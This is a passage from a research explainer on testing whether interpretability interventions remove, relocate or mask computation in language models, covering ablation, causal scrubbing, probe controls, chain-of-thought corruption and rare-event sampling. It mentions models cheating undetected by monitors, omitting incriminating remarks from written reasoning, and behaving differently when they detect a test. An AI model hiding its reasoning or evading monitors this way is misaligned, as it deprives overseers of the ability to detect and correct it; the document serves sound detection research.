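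Ablation can also make a part look less important than it is. In *The Hydra Effect* (2023), removing one attention layer made a later attention layer contribute more, which partly made up for the loss. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) gives a way to estimate this compensation. If an attention head directly adds 0.5 to the correct token's score, but removing it lowers the score by only 0.2, other parts have made up about 0.3.

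*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) reinterprets some of this apparent repair by treating each ablation as a dose, which can be large enough to push an activation well outside its normal range. It therefore helps to test small disturbances as well as complete removal. Researchers should also disturb several parts together, because removing one channel may do no damage if another can do the same job.

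### Causal scrubbing

Resampling can test a whole explanation at once. In Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* (2022), researchers write down which part of a network computes what, and from which inputs. An algorithm then replaces activations with those from other inputs wherever the explanation implies that the swap makes no difference.

Suppose a network receives three numbers, and the explanation is that one unit checks whether the first number is above 3, another checks the second number in the same way, and nothing depends on the third. For the input (5, 1, 7), the algorithm can take the first unit's activation from any input whose first number is above 3, such as (9, 6, 2). It can take the second unit's activation from any input whose second number is 3 or less, and everything else from a random input. If the explanation is right, the network performs as well as before. If the first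 unit also carries information about the third number and the network uses it, the replacements scramble that information and performance falls, so researchers don't have to guess where displaced computation went.

Redwood Research tried this on *induction*, in which a model that has read "A B" predicts B the next time it reads A. A simple account of induction in a two-layer model recovered only 35% of the model's performance. Adding several more paths for information to the account raised this to 86%. For a small model that checks whether parentheses balance, an explanation with three detailed claims recovered 72%.

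A false explanation can pass if its errors cancel out. Suppose the right answer is 1 when exactly one of two random bits is 1, and a network simply outputs the first bit. It is right half the time. If researchers wrongly claim that it outputs the second bit, the method replaces the first bit with a random one, and the network is still right half the time. The explanation looks perfect because the average hasn't changed, even though half of the individual answers have. The method also can't distinguish two features that always occur together in the data. It can even score an explanation higher for leaving out a part of the network that works against the right answer on the inputs tested.

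The scores are hard to interpret. A few months after publication, one of the developers wrote of results around 20% and 50%, "I don't really know what those numbers mean." In a later review, a developer still considered the measure the most reasonable available, but thought nobody had ever produced a very faithful explanation of a non-toy model. This developer wished the team had never tried, and recommended judging interpretability methods by whether they help with practical tasks.

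Others were more positive. One researcher had used the method to confirm an explanation of how a toy model does modular arithmetic, and another liked the idea but worried that its standard was too strict. The missing scale matters less when testing for displacement, because researchers can compare how well the same explanation does in the treated model and the control. The computation required may be a bigger obstacle, since in the worst case it grows exponentially with the size of the explanation.

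### Train new probes

Ablation can show that a part matters without showing what information it carries. To identify that information, researchers can train new probes on the finished model. They should use both linear and nonlinear probes, at layers and token positions that the intervention did not target. Elazar and Goldberg's attacker recovered attributes that the classifier used in training could no longer detect, and Zhou and Tao's probe scored near zero only because it was reading the wrong token.

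But a flexible probe may learn the task itself instead of finding an answer that the network has already computed. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, addressed this with a second, meaningless task. They were testing whether the activations of ELMo, an early language model, reveal a word's part of speech. For the control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary one of 45 labels at random and kept it the same wherever the word appeared. A probe can learn these labels only by memorising them. *Selectivity* is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task:

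| Probe | Part of speech | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 points |
| Nonlinear, one hidden layer | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 points |

The two probes were almost equally accurate, but the nonlinear one could have got most of its accuracy by memorising words. Making the nonlinear probe much smaller raised its selectivity to 16.6 points and lowered its accuracy by only 0.1.

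The same subtraction can prevent a false report of relocation. Suppose that after an intervention, a probe's accuracy at a later layer is 90%, compared with 80% in the control model, and its accuracy on random labels is 72% instead of 60%. Selectivity has fallen from 20 points to 18, so the probe's higher accuracy may only mean that labels have become easier to memorise from that layer, rather than that information has moved there.

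*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) agrees that probes need controls but objects to this kind of control. The word "love" can be a noun or a verb, but it always has the same label in the control task, so the two tasks are hard in different ways. Researchers can design controls for whatever shortcut they suspect. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) used probes to predict which internal states from a chain of thought would recover an answer when transplanted. Early states recovered answers more often, so a probe could have scored well just by detecting a state's position. The researchers therefore shuffled the labels among states at the same position, and all 50 probes did better on the real labels than on the shuffled ones.

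Researchers can check whether the network uses what a probe finds by disturbing the direction that the probe reads and seeing whether the output changes. A failed probe shows only that this kind of probe, trained on this much data, found nothing.

### Corrupt the readable content

If computation has moved into readable text, changing the text should change the answer. Suppose a model writes "7 + 5 = 12" and then has to multiply the result by 3. Researchers change the 12 to 13 and let the model continue. An answer of 39 shows that the model used the edited text, while 36 shows that it ignored or corrected the error. Any other answer suggests that the edit only disrupted the calculation. If 100 trials give 39 in 70 cases, 36 in 20 and something else in 10, the text determined the answer in at least 70. Counting every wrong answer as evidence that the model used the text would raise this to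 80 by including the 10 other answers.

*The Last Word Often Wins* (2026) warns that a model reading a finished chain of thought may just copy a sentence like "the answer is 36". Corrupting an earlier step would then have little effect, even if the model had needed that step when it first wrote the chain. So researchers should remove any stated answer, or corrupt the step before the model writes one.

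Some steps in a reasoning chain don't affect the answer, even when others do. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) replaced steps that an earlier test had marked as dispensable with text from another problem. Accuracy changed by only 0.2 percentage points across 1,733 cases, while the same replacement elsewhere in the chain measurably reduced it.

A model may follow corrupted written reasoning without needing it, so researchers should also measure accuracy with no written reasoning, as Schulz and colleagues did. *Chain-of-Thought Monitoring Can Be Unreliable in Implicit-Influence Settings* (2026) used this test on chains of ownership, in which a model had to work out who was connected to whom. Each chain came with two yes/no questions, so guessing would get both right 25% of the time. With six links, three models scored 95–100% with written reasoning and 35–48% without it. For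 some other models, accuracy without written reasoning didn't fall to 50–62% until the chains had 15 links.

*From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) also finds that task difficulty affects whether the written reasoning determines the answer. A test on easy problems may therefore suggest that a model's written reasoning doesn't determine its answers, even if it does on hard problems. None of these tests can reveal reasoning that the model left out of the text.

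### Check behaviour separately

For omitted thoughts, the best evidence is the model's behaviour, measured in a way that wasn't used in training. Zhou and Tao's hidden tests revealed cheating that did not show up in the monitors' scores. But a small check will probably miss rare behaviour, so finding none doesn't show that it has stopped.

If a behaviour occurs with probability *p*, the chance of seeing none in *n* independent samples is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives

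n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3 / p

By the *rule of three*, zero events in *n* samples means, with 95% confidence, that the rate is below about 3/n. *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) traces the classic discussion to a 1983 article by Hanley and Lippman-Hand, who stressed that seeing no events doesn't mean there is no risk.

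To rule out a rate of 0.1%, researchers need about 3,000 samples without an event. To rule out the rate of 1.5 in 100,000 from the review of OpenAI's accidental grading, they need about 200,000 such samples, or two billion tokens if each sample is 10,000 tokens long. An average such as the monitorability score cannot replace these samples.

These numbers hold only for a perfect detector. If the detector catches only half the events, researchers need twice as many samples. If they want to rule out 100 behaviours with 95% confidence overall, the limit for each rises from 3/n to about 7.6/n. Samples from the same few prompts also provide less evidence, because they aren't independent.

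A result of zero is easy to misread. *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026) describes an experiment on how a model responds to rare tool failures. At the three lowest failure rates, none of the 90 sets of trials contained a failure. The graph fell to zero, as the researchers' hypothesis predicted, but only because they had run too few trials.

### Repeat with other seeds and inputs

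One training run may not be typical. Suppose an intervention causes relocation in a third of runs. The chance of seeing no relocation in three runs is (2/3)³, or about 30%, and it takes eight runs to bring that chance below 5%. Zhou and Tao's three runs per monitor were therefore too few to estimate how often each outcome occurs. Eight runs of a frontier model would be far too expensive, so developers have to repeat the experiment on smaller models and hope that the result also holds for larger ones.

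Testing on new inputs can reveal problems that the original inputs don't. Drori's circuits for choosing a pronoun looked correct until the sentences contained two people of the same gender. Even on the original inputs, an average can hide problems. In one test by Miller and colleagues, the middle half of the scores for individual sentences spanned up to 50 percentage points. They recommend reporting the worst case as well as the average.

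### From results to outcomes

To distinguish relocation from masking, researchers also need to reduce the treated part to what people can read and leave the rest of the model unchanged. For example, they can round concept scores to yes or no, replace each pixel in a generated map with the nearest real map colour, or paraphrase a chain of thought. If performance falls, the treated part was probably carrying information that people couldn't read.

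The table shows the typical pattern for each outcome, compared with the control:

| Test | Removal | Relocation | Masking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strip the treated part to its readable content | Little damage | Little damage | Substantial damage |
| Disturb the other parts | No extra damage | Extra damage | No extra damage |
| Train new probes | Information is in readable form, or weaker everywhere | Information is weaker in the treated part and stronger elsewhere | Information is still in the treated part |
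| Corrupt the readable content | Answer follows it more, if the work is now readable | Answer follows it less | Answer follows it no more than before |
| Check behaviour and task performance | Behaviour or skill is gone, or now has a readable basis | Little change | Little change |

The control is essential for the relocation column because, if disturbing another part does as much damage in the control, the opaque computation was probably there all along. A test can also find evidence of both masking and relocation, for example if stripping the treated part raises the loss by 0.10 nats and disturbing another part raises it by 0.25 nats more than in the control. These two figures don't show exactly how much of each occurred, because other parts may compensate for either change.

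Two kinds of masking don't fit the pattern. When a model omits an incriminating remark that its answer never depended on, paraphrasing the remaining text does no damage, and only the behaviour check is likely to reveal the problem. When researchers change only their description of a model, as with Drori's circuits, the model gives the same results, so they have to test the description with causal scrubbing or new inputs.

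### Why the tests cannot prove that nothing moved

Researchers can show that displaced computation exists by finding it in one place, but to show that it doesn't exist, they would have to rule out every place, form and input. The places alone are too many to test in every combination. By Hanna and colleagues' count, GPT-2's smallest version has 32,491 connections between its attention heads and feed-forward layers. Testing each one separately is feasible, but there are about 528 million pairs, and a computation with three interchangeable copies might survive the removal of any two.

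Several explanations can also pass the same tests. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a tiny network, with two hidden layers of three neurons, to compute XOR. They found 85 different circuits within it that each did the task perfectly. They also found 159 ways to match two candidate algorithms to the network's neurons, all with perfect scores. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) argues more generally that such evidence narrows the answer to a class of models that we can't tell apart using the available data and assumptions. Models in that class may differ in whether they contain displaced computation.

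Additional samples have limited value. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) proves that for any fixed scoring rule and any maximum number of independent trials, there is a rate of harm below which finding no harm isn't informative evidence of safety. More varied prompts don't remove this limit, and it becomes stricter if the model behaves differently when it detects a test.

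A guarantee requires a limit on what the unread channel can carry. Perfectly accurate yes/no concept scores provide such a limit, but real scores are rarely perfect. LEACE also provides one, but only for information that can be read linearly, and the rest of the network may not be linear.
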